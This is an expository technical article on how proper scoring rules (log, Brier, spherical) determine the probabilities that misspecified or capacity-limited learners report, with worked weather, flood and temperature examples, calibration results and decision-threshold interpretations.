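# What limited or misspecified learners report under different proper scoring rules

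## How a scoring rule selects the nearest report a learner can make

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the rule computes a number from the 70% and whether it rained. Some authors treat this number as a reward, but most recent work treats it as a loss, where lower is better, as do the formulas below.

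Meteorologists were the first to need such grades. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount that Brier proposed a squared-error rule in 1950 because he wanted a grade that dishonest forecasters could not game, and that McCarthy first stated the general requirement clearly in 1956. Economists now use scoring rules to elicit people's beliefs, the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use them to grade their users, and statisticians and machine-learning engineers fit models by minimising them.

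A learner here is any procedure that outputs probabilities, called its report, and adjusts itself to lower its loss, such as a regression, a neural network or a person practising with feedback. Under the usual scoring rules the best report is the true probability, but a learner can make only the reports in its model class, which may contain only straight lines when the truth is curved. A learner whose model class leaves out the true probabilities is misspecified. If the cause is too few parameters, levels or inputs rather than a wrong choice of form, the learner is also capacity-limited. Either way, given enough data, it ends up at the report in its class nearest to the true probabilities, and each scoring rule measures nearness differently.

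### Why the true probability is the best report

The Brier rule adds up the squared differences between report and outcome over all possible outcomes. In the rain forecast, the possible outcomes are rain and no rain, so a report of q for rain receives a penalty of 2(1 − q)² on a wet day and 2q² on a dry one. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a report of 70% receives a penalty of 0.18 when it rains and 0.98 when it does not, which averages to 0.42. Reports of 50% and 90% both average 0.50, and a report of 100% averages 0.60. The average penalty for a report of q is 0.42 + 2(q − 0.7)², so 70% is the unique best report.

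A reasonable-looking rule can easily lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, it is 1 − q on a wet day and q on a dry one. With a true chance of rain of 70%, the average penalty is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a forecaster should announce certain rain. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, find that among losses that raise the difference to a positive power, only the square makes the true probability the best report.

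Write S(q, y) for the loss from reporting the distribution q when the outcome is y. The rule is proper if, whatever the true distribution p, no report has a lower expected loss than p itself. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. A rule that assigns a loss of 1 when the report is on the wrong side of 50%, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. If the true chance is 70%, reports of 51% and 99% have the same expected loss, so a learner could learn from this rule only which outcome is more likely, not its probability.

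### Expected loss is a constant plus a distance

Let L(p, q) be the expected loss of report q when the truth is p, that is, the sum over outcomes of p(y) S(q, y). Define two further quantities from it:

H(p) = L(p, p)

d(p, q) = L(p, q) − L(p, p)

It follows at once that

L(p, q) = H(p) + d(p, q).

This identity just subtracts a term and adds it back, but it is informative because strict propriety guarantees that d(p, q) is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The first term, the entropy, is the loss that even a perfect forecaster incurs because the world is uncertain. The second, the divergence d(p, q), is the extra expected loss from reporting q when the truth is p. In the rain example, the entropy is 0.42 and the divergence is 2(q − 0.7)².

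H(p) does not depend on the report, so a learner that minimises expected loss over its model class also minimises the divergence from the truth over that class. Statisticians often describe fitting as minimising a divergence. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), for example, describe estimation in *Proper Local Scoring Rules* as minimising a divergence between the data and a family of distributions. The best approximation is the member of the class with the smallest divergence from the truth.

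Most learners produce a separate report for each input. The split then holds for each input, and the learner minimises the average divergence over the inputs it meets. If it could choose each report freely, the averaging would make no difference. But usually a few parameters govern all the reports, so a change that improves the report for one input can worsen it for another. The resulting compromise depends on how common each input is and how much divergence each error adds under the chosen rule.

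For a yes-or-no outcome, the entropy of a strictly proper rule, plotted against the true probability, is an arch that bends downwards everywhere. The expected loss of a fixed report q, plotted on the same axes, is a straight line that touches the arch at q and lies above it elsewhere. The divergence is the vertical gap between the line and the arch at the true probability. Harremoës (2017), in *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization*, draws the same picture upside down, with a convex curve and a tangent below it. Where the arch bends sharply, the gap widens quickly, so even a small error there adds a lot to the expected loss. Different rules have arches that bend most sharply in different places.

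### The log, Brier and spherical rules

Three strictly proper rules appear often in the literature. In the table, k runs over the possible outcomes, and ‖q‖ is the Euclidean length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities.

| Rule | Loss when y happens | Entropy | Divergence of report q from truth p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −log q(y) | −Σ p(k) log p(k) | Σ p(k) log[p(k)/q(k)] |
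| Brier | (1 − q(y))² + Σ q(k)² over the other outcomes | 1 − Σ p(k)² | Σ (p(k) − q(k))² |
| Spherical | −q(y)/‖q‖ | −‖p‖ | ‖p‖ (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between p and q |

The divergence of the log rule is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from truth to report. It depends on ratios of probabilities and has no upper limit. A learner that gives zero probability to something that can happen has an infinite expected loss. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014) note in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, the log rule is essentially the only proper rule whose loss depends solely on the probability given to what happened. Losses under the other two rules also depend on how the learner spread the remaining probability.

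For the Brier rule, the divergence is the squared straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. An error of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question gives a divergence of 0.0002 whether the true probability is 1% or 50%, and no error can give a divergence above 2.

The spherical rule is the least familiar of the three, and Waghmare and Ziegel place its origin in psychology. Each distribution can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, with one coordinate per outcome. Dividing by ‖q‖ removes the effect of the reported arrow's length, so only its direction matters. The expected loss −Σ p(k) q(k)/‖q‖ is then minus the length of the true arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two. Subtracting the entropy −‖p‖ gives the divergence in the table. For any single truth, ‖p‖ is constant, so the nearest report is the one at the smallest angle. Across many inputs, ‖p‖ weights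 the errors. The true arrow has length 1 when one outcome is certain and 0.32 when ten outcomes are equally likely, so the same angular error adds about three times as much to the divergence in the first case.

These distances can disagree about which of two wrong reports is nearer the truth. Suppose the true chance of rain in a dry town is 5%, and one forecaster always reports 1% while another always reports 10%. The 1% report is nearer under the Brier rule, with a divergence of 0.0032 against 0.0050, and under the spherical rule, with 0.0009 against 0.0016. The log rule reverses the order, with divergences of 0.041 for the 1% report and 0.017 for the 10% report, because 1% is too low by a factor of five while 10% is too high by only a factor of two. A learner restricted to those two reports would therefore settle on 10% under the log rule and 1% under the others. More days of weather would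 only make the two rankings more certain. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable.

### What enough data does, and what it cannot do

Nobody knows p, so in practice a learner can't compute its expected loss and instead minimises its average loss over the cases it has seen. For yes-or-no outcomes, Theorem 1 of *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) gives conditions under which the fitted parameters converge in probability to the ones that minimise expected loss, even if the model is wrong. The theorem assumes a strictly proper rule, parameters confined to a closed and bounded set, a loss that depends smoothly on the report, a report that depends smoothly on the parameters, and limits on how extreme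 the losses and inputs can be. The data may be a time series, provided that its statistical behaviour stays the same and the influence of the past fades fast enough.

The proof has a gap because it infers from strict propriety that the best approximation is unique. Strict propriety guarantees a unique best report among all reports, but not among those a restricted learner can make. A learner that can report only 40% or 60% for heads on a fair coin has two equally good options under each of the three rules above, and chance decides which looks better on the data so far, however many tosses there are. The expected loss still converges to the lowest value the class allows. Elliott and colleagues state this weaker result for rules that are proper but not strictly proper. The theorem holds when the best approximation is unique.

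If the model class contains the true probabilities, the learner's reports converge to them under every strictly proper rule, because the truth has zero divergence under each. The choice of rule then affects only how much data the learner needs, and the log rule, which amounts to maximum likelihood, needs the least. If the class does not contain the truth, the learner generally reports different probabilities under different rules even with unlimited data, although the reports sometimes coincide when the problem has enough symmetry. The efficiency of maximum likelihood is also no longer a reason to prefer it, because that result assumes a correct model.

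This permanent gap is easily confused with two temporary ones. Call the best approximation q\*, the report that minimises the average loss over n observed cases qₙ, and the report at which training actually stopped r. The learner's expected loss is then

L(p, r) = H(p) + d(p, q\*) + [L(p, qₙ) − L(p, q\*)] + [L(p, r) − L(p, qₙ)].

The terms after the entropy are the errors due to the model class, finite data and incomplete optimisation. The optimisation error can be negative, because stopping early sometimes keeps a learner from fitting noise. Of these three, only the model-class error remains with unlimited data and perfect training.

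The choice of rule also affects the two temporary errors, which complicates comparisons between rules. Dawid and colleagues show that, with finite data, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the best approximation. Its variance depends on how much the slope of the loss varies from case to case and on how sharply the expected loss curves at its minimum, and both depend on the rule.

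Optimisation can differ even more between rules. Many learners produce an unrestricted number and pass it through the S-shaped logistic function to get a probability. For a linear model of this kind, the log loss is convex, so it has no local minimum worse than the best one. Buja and colleagues show that squared error is not convex in this setting. This matters in practice when a learner is confidently wrong. Suppose it gives a probability of q = 0.1% to something that always happens (p = 1). The slope of the log loss in the raw output is q − p, about −1, so training corrects the error strongly. The slope of the Brier score is 4q(1 − q)(q − p), about −0.004. Gradient descent could then stall for a very long time, and an observer might mistake the result for the learner's nearest report. A difference between learners trained under different rules is evidence about their best approximations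 only if it persists with more data and better optimisation.

### Each rule as a weighted sum of decisions

For yes-or-no outcomes, we can understand what a divergence measures more concretely by looking at the decisions people make using the report. Elliott and colleagues use the example of a storm forecast on a coast, where a fisherman stays ashore if he expects a storm and a restaurant owner calls in fewer staff. Each can err by acting when no storm comes or by failing to act when one does. If we scale the costs of these two mistakes to add up to one, a false alarm costs c and a missed storm costs 1 − c. When the true chance of a storm is p, acting costs c(1 − p) on average and not acting costs (1 − c)p. Acting has the lower average cost exactly when p exceeds c, so c is the decision threshold. The fisherman might act above 25% because he could lose his boat, while the owner might act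 only above 75% because being short of staff on a fine day costs more than having too many during a storm.

A wrong report harms only the people whose thresholds lie between it and the true probability. If the true chance is 40% and the report is 20%, the fisherman goes to sea when he should have stayed at home. His regret, the extra expected cost of acting on the report instead of the true probability, is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, which is the distance between the true probability and his threshold. The restaurant owner keeps a full staff either way and loses nothing. If the report had been 60%, an error of the same size in the other direction, neither of them would have lost anything, but somebody with a threshold of 50% would have lost 0.10.

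Imagine a whole population of such people, with w(t) as the weight on those whose threshold is t. Adding up their regret gives

d(p, q) = ∫ from p to q of (t − p) w(t) dt.

When q lies below p, t − p changes sign and the direction of integration reverses, so the integral is still positive. Conversely, essentially every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a sum of this kind, with its own threshold weight w. Buja and colleagues credit this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, Savage in 1971 and, in its most general form, Schervish in 1989.

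For a smooth rule, let S₁(q) be the loss if the event happens and S₀(q) the loss if it does not. Propriety requires the expected loss p S₁(q) + (1 − p) S₀(q) to have zero slope at q = p for every p, so −S₁′(p)/(1 − p) and S₀′(p)/p must equal the same number, w(p). The slope of the expected loss at any report q is then (q − p) w(q), and integrating it from p to q gives the formula above. If w is positive everywhere, the expected loss rises as q moves away from p in either direction, so the rule is strictly proper. The rule that penalizes only being on the wrong side of 50% has all its weight at that threshold, so it gives reports of 51% and 99% the same loss.

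The log rule, whose weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), gives a quick check. If the storm comes, everyone whose threshold t is above the report q has failed to act and loses 1 − t. Multiplying that loss by the weight gives 1/t, and integrating 1/t from q to 1 gives a total weighted loss of −log q, which is the log rule's penalty.

Elliott and colleagues list the weights for all three rules. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change its minimiser, so only the shape of the weight matters. The last four columns give each rule's weight relative to its value at 50%.

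| Rule | Threshold weight at t, up to scale | 1% or 99% | 10% or 90% | 25% or 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 25 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Brier | constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | (1 − 2t + 2t²)^(−3/2) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1 |

Under the log rule, the weight on a threshold grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. This suits people who act on slight chances, or who hold off until they are nearly certain. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally. The spherical rule puts the most weight on thresholds near 50%, but its weight at the extremes is still about a third of its peak. A learner that cannot be right everywhere tends to give up accuracy where the weight is small. If the learner is fitting a curve, this can change its reports along the whole curve.

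The weights also explain why the rules rank reports differently for the dry town. With a true chance of 5%, a report of 1% misleads people whose thresholds lie between 1% and 5%, and a report of 10% misleads those with thresholds between 5% and 10%. The second range is slightly wider, so the 10% report causes more total regret under the Brier rule's equal weights and the spherical rule's nearly equal weights at these low thresholds. The log rule's weight falls from about 101 at a threshold of 1% to 21 at 5% and 11 at 10%, which is enough to make the total regret larger for the 1% report.

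All three weights are symmetric about 50%, so they treat somebody who dreads a missed storm the same as somebody who dreads a false alarm. Elliott and colleagues see no general reason why a public forecast should do that, and a proper rule doesn't need a symmetric weight. Any positive weight yields a strictly proper rule, as long as the resulting losses stay finite for reports strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the weight 1/t, which is heavy at low thresholds and light at high ones, gives a loss of q when there is no storm and q − 1 − log q when there is. Parry and colleagues point out that practically any decision problem also generates a proper rule, in which the loss of a report is the loss from the action that would be best if the report were true.

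The choice of weight matters little in the long run for a learner that can represent the truth, because a correct report has no regret at any threshold. For a rigid learner, such as a linear model, some errors remain, and the weight determines whose decisions they make worse. Buja and colleagues therefore expect adapting the weight to the decision at hand to help most when the model is rigid and much less when it is flexible.

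## A learner with only a few probability levels

The simplest limit on a learner is how many different probabilities it can report. A weather app with the labels "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" has three levels, and a language model that states its confidence only in steps of ten percent has eleven. Whether such a learner's best reports differ between proper scoring rules depends on whether it can choose the values of its levels, which situations share a level, or both.

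### One free number for several situations

A weather app without a wind gauge must report one probability of rain for both east and west winds. The two winds are equally common, and rain falls on 10% of days with an east wind and 50% of days with a west wind. If the app can report any probability, its best choice under every strictly proper rule is the average, 30%.

To see why, let situation i make up a share λᵢ of the cases and have true probability pᵢ, and let p̄ = Σ λᵢ pᵢ be the average. Then, for any report q,

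Σ λᵢ L(pᵢ, q) = L(p̄, q), because the true probabilities enter L only as multipliers, and

L(p̄, q) > L(p̄, p̄) unless q = p̄, because the rule is strictly proper.

The threshold weight has no influence here, because it changes how steep the expected loss is but not where its slope is zero.

The rules do differ over how much the shared number costs. Subtracting the average entropy of the situations from the expected loss gives an identity that *Learning to Rank With Bregman Divergences and Monotone Retargeting* (2012) uses to show that the mean is optimal:

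Σ λᵢ d(pᵢ, q) = Σ λᵢ d(pᵢ, p̄) + d(p̄, q).

The last term vanishes when the learner reports the average. The term before it is the extra loss from merging the situations, and no choice of report can reduce it. This extra loss equals the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies, so it depends on the scoring rule.

The divergences of proper rules are Bregman divergences. According to *Robust Bregman Clustering* (2018), these are the only losses for which the average is always the best single number. A learner that minimised the absolute distance to the true probabilities would instead report their median.

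### When a restricted learner is calibrated

The app's 30% is a poor forecast on any particular day, but it is calibrated, since rain falls on 30% of the days that get it. Minimising a proper loss does not always produce calibrated reports, however. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show this in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* and work out the conditions under which it does. People often assume that it does so in general, and the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, has made this claim about logistic regression.

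Their first result concerns relabelling, which means replacing every report of, say, 30% with some other number, every report of 40% with another, and so on. For any strictly proper rule, a learner is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling would lower its expected loss. This follows from the averaging result, since the best single report for all the cases that receive the report v is their average true probability. If every v already equals that average, relabelling can't help. If some v doesn't, replacing it with the average lowers the expected loss.

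So a learner can be far from the truth and still calibrated, provided that its model class allows relabelling. A decision tree, for example, uses a series of questions to sort cases into groups, called leaves, and gives each leaf its own probability. Changing those probabilities produces another tree of the same size, so a tree whose leaf values minimise a proper loss is calibrated however few leaves it has.

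Logistic regression can't adjust each reported probability separately. In the counterexample from Błasiok and colleagues, half the cases are "no", with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The best S-shaped curve under the log rule reports 75% for an input of about 0.76, where "yes" happens half the time, and 90% for an input of about 1.5, where it always happens. Moving the 75% down to 50% and the 90% up to 100% would lower the loss, but logistic regression can only fit S-shaped curves, not the steps this would create. A learner that reported 50% for every input would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss than the S-shaped curve.

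Most learners fall somewhere between the tree and the logistic curve, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It allows only smooth adjustments, in which the changes made to two reports differ by no more than the reports themselves do. Let G be the most that such an adjustment could reduce the squared error (y − q)², which is half the Brier loss. Let E be the smooth calibration error, the largest average of (y − q) η(q) over functions η that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. Then

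E² ≤ G ≤ 2E.

For example, if no smooth adjustment could reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar bound holds for the log rule if the adjustments apply to the log-odds, log[q/(1 − q)], instead of the probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the result to more than two outcomes.

Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large neural networks are often calibrated because an extra layer or two could make any simple adjustment to the predictions that lowers the loss, so training would already have made it. They offer this as a heuristic, and their theorems concern expected loss over the population. If a network has memorised a small training set, such adjustments may no longer lower its loss on that set but still lower it substantially on new data, which would fit the poor calibration of earlier image classifiers.

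### Fixed levels and errors of equal size

If someone else fixes a learner's probability levels, the learner can't relabel them, and the best report depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the learner may report only 60% or 80%. The divergences between the true probability and each allowed report are as follows:

| Rule | Report 60% | Report 80% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
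| Log | 0.0216 | 0.0282 | 60% |
| Brier | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | tie |
| Spherical | 0.0127 | 0.0097 | 80% |

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that this pattern is general for yes-or-no outcomes. If the true probability is p, the Brier rule gives the same expected loss to the reports p + γ and p − γ, both strictly between 0 and 1. When p is above 50%, the log rule gives a lower expected loss to p − γ, which is more uncertain because it is nearer 50%, and the spherical rule gives a lower one to p + γ. When p is below 50%, p + γ is the more uncertain report, and it has the lower expected loss under the log rule and the higher one under the spherical rule. When p is exactly 50%, the two reports tie under all three rules.

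His proof for the log rule starts from γ = 0, where the two reports coincide, and tracks the difference between their expected losses as γ grows. With q here standing for 1 − p, the difference changes at the rate

2γ²(p² − q²) / [(p² − γ²)(q² − γ²)],

which is positive whenever p exceeds q, so the confident report falls steadily further behind. For the spherical rule he tracks the cosine of the angle between report and truth. As the error grows, the cosine falls at a rate proportional to γ divided by the cube of the report's length. The confident report is the longer arrow, so its cosine falls more slowly.

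The threshold weights give a shorter proof that covers all three rules at once. Consider two people, one with a threshold u below the truth and one with a threshold u above it, where u is less than γ. The cautious report misleads the first person and the confident report misleads the second, and each has a regret of u. The difference between the divergences is therefore

d(p, p + γ) − d(p, p − γ) = ∫ from 0 to γ of u [w(p + u) − w(p − u)] du.

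When p is above 50%, p + u is further from 50% than p − u. The log weight grows with distance from 50%, the spherical weight shrinks, and the Brier weight stays the same, which determines the sign in each case.

If both reports are too uncertain, the less uncertain one has the lower loss under the log rule because it is nearer the truth, so the rule doesn't favour vagueness as such. The log rule's lean towards underconfident reports and the spherical rule's lean towards overconfident ones are also slight in the middle of the scale. With a truth of 70%, an overconfident report of up to about 78.9% still does better than 60% under the log rule, and an underconfident report of 61.2% or more does better than 80% under the spherical rule.

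Machete suggests choosing a rule according to which error would do more damage. He recommends the log rule for forecasts of drought in Britain, where understating a small risk could leave water companies unprepared, and the spherical rule for extreme inflation, where overstating the risk could set off panic buying. This advice works only when the event is unlikely. Once a drought is more likely than not, the log rule tends to favour understating its probability, as it does in the choice between 60% and 80%. Someone who always considers a missed drought worse than a false alarm needs an asymmetric threshold weight.

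### Where the learner switches between two levels

Near 0 the rules diverge much more. Suppose a learner can report only 1% or 20%. As the true probability rises from zero, it reports 1% at first and switches to 20% where the two expected losses are equal. Setting the divergences equal in the weighted-decision formula puts the switch at

b = ∫ t w(t) dt / ∫ w(t) dt, with both integrals running from the lower level to the upper one.

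In other words, the switch comes at the w-weighted average of the decision thresholds between the two levels. Under the Brier rule that is the midpoint, 10.5%. The log rule puts heavy weight on thresholds near 1%, which lowers the switch point to about 6.6%. Under the spherical rule, the weight rises slowly towards 50%, so the switch point is slightly above the midpoint, at about 11.4%.

If the true chance of a flood is 8%, the learner reports 20% under the log rule and 1% under the other two. A report of 20% leads people with thresholds between 8% and 20% to take precautions they should have skipped, while a report of 1% leads people with thresholds between 1% and 8% to go without precautions they needed.

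Using only a few probability levels can make real forecasts less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions in world politics, and rounded each to the midpoint of one of two, three or seven equal ranges. Average Brier scores rose by 31% with two levels, 12% with three and 2% with seven. Scores for the best 2% of forecasters rose far more, by 562%, 236% and 40% on average, or by 142%, 55% and 10% on the median question.

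Friedman and colleagues also compared the Brier and log rules for forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven ranges, which rounding moves to about 7% or 93%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding improved the median log score by 7.5% and the median Brier score by only 0.5%. For the best forecasters, it worsened the median log score by 55% and the median Brier score by 32%. Both differences fit the log rule's heavy weight on extreme thresholds. Making a near-certain forecast less extreme improves the log score more if the near-certainty was unjustified, and worsens it more if it was justified. The comparison is rough because forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the data, and Friedman and colleagues had to alter them to avoid infinite losses under the log rule.

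### Choosing which situations to merge

A learner may also choose its levels. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) gives the example of a referee who judges fouls partly from what he saw and partly from how often the player commits them. He can't remember a rate for every player, so he sorts players into a few categories by how often they foul and treats everyone in a category alike. His best categories satisfy two conditions. Each boundary lies where the two neighbouring levels give equal expected loss, and each level minimises the expected loss for its own category. The paper expresses the second condition as an equation in the referee's two error rates. But its measure of loss is the divergence of a strictly proper rule, so by the averaging result the best level is simply the average foul rate in the category.

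The best report for any given category is therefore the same under all the rules, but the best way to group situations into categories can differ. Suppose a learner with two levels faces three equally common situations, with true probabilities of 1%, 20% and 50%. At least two must share a level. For each pair that could share one, the table gives the increase in loss, measured as the sum of the two divergences from the shared report.

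| Situations merged | Shared report | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | 10.5% | 0.115 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| 20% and 50% | 35% | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.055 |
| 1% and 50% | 25.5% | 0.386 | 0.240 | 0.122 |

Under the log rule, the learner reports 1% for the first situation and 35% for the other two. Under the Brier and spherical rules, it reports 10.5% for the first two and 50% for the third. Merging the first and third situations is the worst option under all three rules. Nguyen and Nguyen (2019), in *Minimizing Impurity Partition Under Constraints*, prove more generally that cuts through the space of probabilities separate the best groups, so with a yes-or-no outcome a learner needs only to merge situations with neighbouring probabilities. They also show that splitting one situation between two levels never helps.

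In this example, the log rule only narrowly favors a different grouping. If the rarest event had a probability of 2% instead of 1%, merging the lower pair would add about 0.095 to the log loss, and the learner would choose the same groups under all three rules. The switch happens at about 1.6%. The difference between 1% and 2% has little effect on the Brier and spherical scores, but the log score is sensitive to the ratio between them.

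A learner might also fail to find its best groups. A common method, the Lloyd-Max algorithm, alternates between setting each level to its group's average and moving each situation to the nearest level until nothing changes. Suppose a learner under the Brier rule starts with the upper pair merged, so that its levels are 1% and 35%. The boundary is then 18%, so the 20% situation stays where it is, and the learner never discovers that the other grouping would add less than half as much loss. A learner under the log rule can instead get stuck with the lower pair merged, at levels of 10.5% and 50%. Under the spherical rule, the boundary between 1% and 35% is about 20.5%, so the 20% situation moves and the learner reaches its best grouping. With so few situations, comparing every cut directly is safer.

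### Who decides wrongly

Suppose three people use these reports, with decision thresholds of 5%, 15% and 40%. Their regret is on the same scale as in the storm example.

| Threshold | Situations in which to act | With reports of 1%, 35%, 35% (log) | With reports of 10.5%, 10.5%, 50% (Brier, spherical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% and 50% | No mistake | Acts at 1%, regret 0.04 |
| 15% | 20% and 50% | No mistake | Fails to act at 20%, regret 0.05 |
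| 40% | 50% only | Fails to act at 50%, regret 0.10 |  No mistake |

More generally, the log learner's reports mislead everyone with a threshold between 20% and 50%, each in exactly one of the three situations, and no one else. The other reports do the same for thresholds between 1% and 20%. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, and the first range is wider and has larger regrets, so merging the lower pair scores better under that rule. Merging the upper pair scores better under the log rule only because it puts so much weight on thresholds of a few percent.

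Checking calibration would not help these people choose a forecaster. Events that the log learner gives 35% happen 35% of the time, and events that the other learner gives 10.5% happen 10.5% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated. The log learner separates the rarest event from the rest, while the other separates the most likely one, so neither has all the information that the other has. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) credits Patton with showing that rankings can depend on the scoring rule in such cases. If one calibrated learner could make every distinction that the other makes and more, every strictly proper rule would rank it first, because merging situations that have different true probabilities always worsens the expected score.

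The same choice arises at each split in a decision tree. A tree-building program picks the split that most reduces the average entropy of the groups, usually measured by either the Gini criterion, which is the Brier rule's entropy, or cross-entropy, which is the log rule's. *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees* (2013) notes that many software packages offer both and default to Gini. If a tree could split the three situations only once, it would split between 20% and 50% under Gini and between 1% and 20% under cross-entropy. The same paper reports Breiman's observation that Gini tends to give purer groups, especially with more than two outcomes. This tendency does not predict every case, since here cross-entropy isolates the nearly pure group.

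Researchers have disputed how much the choice of splitting measure matters in practice. As *Improved Information Gain Estimates for Decision Tree Induction* (2012) recounts, Mingers claimed in 1989 that the measure affects a tree's size but not its accuracy. Buntine and Niblett in 1992, and Liu and White in 1994, found his statistical analysis flawed and concluded that the measure substantially affects errors on new data.

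The disagreement soon matters less as the learner gains levels. Varshney and Varshney show that the average divergence for a learner with K well-placed levels falls roughly in proportion to 1/K² once K is large, so doubling the levels cuts it to about a quarter. The best spacing still depends on the rule, because the density of levels around t is proportional to the cube root of the product of w(t) and the frequency of true probabilities near t. If all true probabilities are equally common, the log learner places its levels about three times as densely near 1% as near 50%, the Brier learner spaces them evenly, and the spherical learner places them about 30% more sparsely near 1% than near 50%.

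## One bell curve for an outcome with two likely values

A learner with infinitely many reports to choose from still can't report the true distribution if all of them have the wrong shape. For example, the noon temperature in a mountain village might depend on a warm wind. On the 70% of days without wind, the temperature follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0°C. On the other 30%, the wind blows and the distribution is centred on 8°C. Both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1°C. Nobody can tell beforehand whether the wind will blow, so the true forecast has two peaks. The learner, however, can report only a single normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation s.

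Temperature is continuous, so p and q are now densities, and integrals replace the sums in the three rules. The log and spherical rules keep their formulas, with ‖q‖ now the square root of ∫q². The continuous counterpart of the Brier rule is the quadratic rule, ∫q² − 2q(y).

### The best bell curve under each rule

Under the log rule, the expected loss is

log s + ½ log 2π + [V + (μ − m)²] / (2s²),

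where μ = 2.4 and V = 14.44 are the mean and variance of the truth. Each peak has a variance of 1, and the gap between them adds 0.7 × 0.3 × 8² = 13.44. The loss is lowest when m = μ and s² = V, so the learner reports a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 3.8. As Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019) note in *Variational f-divergence Minimization*, the best single normal distribution under this rule copies the mean and variance of any truth, whatever its shape.

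The other two rules depend on how much the report overlaps with the truth. Write N(m; a, v) for the height at m of a normal density with mean a and variance v. Then ∫q² = 1/(2s√π), and

∫pq = 0.7 N(m; 0, 1 + s²) + 0.3 N(m; 8, 1 + s²).

If m is near 0 and s is small, the second term is only a few millionths of the first, so we can drop it and set m = 0. The expected quadratic loss becomes

1/(2s√π) − 1.4/√(2π(1 + s²)),

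whose slope in s is zero when (1 + 1/s²)^(3/2) = 0.7 × 2√2. The learner therefore reports a standard deviation of about 1.32. The expected spherical loss is proportional to −0.7 √(s/(1 + s²)), which is lowest at s = 1.

The spherical rule also has a second, worse minimum near 8°C, and a learner that started there could get stuck. The quadratic rule has no such minimum, because when a distant peak has less than about 35% of the probability, widening a bell curve centered there always lowers the loss until the curve reaches the larger peak.

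The three reports make very different errors:

| Noon temperature | Truth | Log: mean 2.4, s.d. 3.8 | Quadratic: mean 0, s.d. 1.32 | Spherical: mean 0, s.d. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −2 and 2 | 67% | 33% | 87% | 95% |
| Between 3 and 5 | 0.13% | 19% | 1.1% | 0.13% |
| Above 6 | 29% | 17% | 0.0003% | 0.0000001% |

Suppose a road crew closes the road below a snowy slope whenever the chance of a temperature above 6°C exceeds 10%. The crew correctly closes the road if it relies on the log report, and wrongly leaves it open if it relies on either of the others. Now suppose a film crew needs slush and drives up whenever the chance of 3 to 5°C exceeds 10%. It drives up every day, almost always for nothing, if it relies on the log report, and correctly stays home if it relies on either of the others.

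### Why the log rule covers both peaks

The divergence of the log rule adds up p log(p/q) over all temperatures. This term grows without limit as q approaches zero where p is positive, but it is almost zero where q is positive and p is almost zero. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning generative models, derives "mode-covering" from this asymmetry, a mode being a peak. Mode-covering, also called mass-covering, means that the learner spreads probability over every temperature that can occur, even if that means giving some to temperatures that can't. Misplaced probability still increases the divergence indirectly, because it leaves less for the temperatures that do occur.

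In the village, a learner that reported the spherical rule's bell curve would have an average log loss of 1.4 on calm days and 33.4 on windy ones. With the wide curve, the averages are 2.5 and 3.4. The wide curve therefore raises the loss by about 1.1 on an average calm day and lowers it by 30 on an average windy day.

Under the quadratic rule, the divergence is ∫(p − q)², so missing the smaller peak entirely adds only 0.3² × 0.28, or about 0.025. Machete's result that the Brier rule penalises opposite errors equally also holds for densities under the quadratic rule, so excess probability is penalised as heavily as missing probability. This is also why the quadratic report is wider than the larger peak. The true density at 0°C is 0.28, but a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 has a height of 0.40 there. Raising the standard deviation to 1.32 lowers the height to 0.30 and reduces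 the total divergence from 0.051 to 0.040. The wide log report has a quadratic divergence of 0.098.

The spherical rule compares only directions, and a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 has exactly the same direction as the larger peak. Widening the curve would make it match the larger peak less closely without bringing it noticeably closer to the smaller one.

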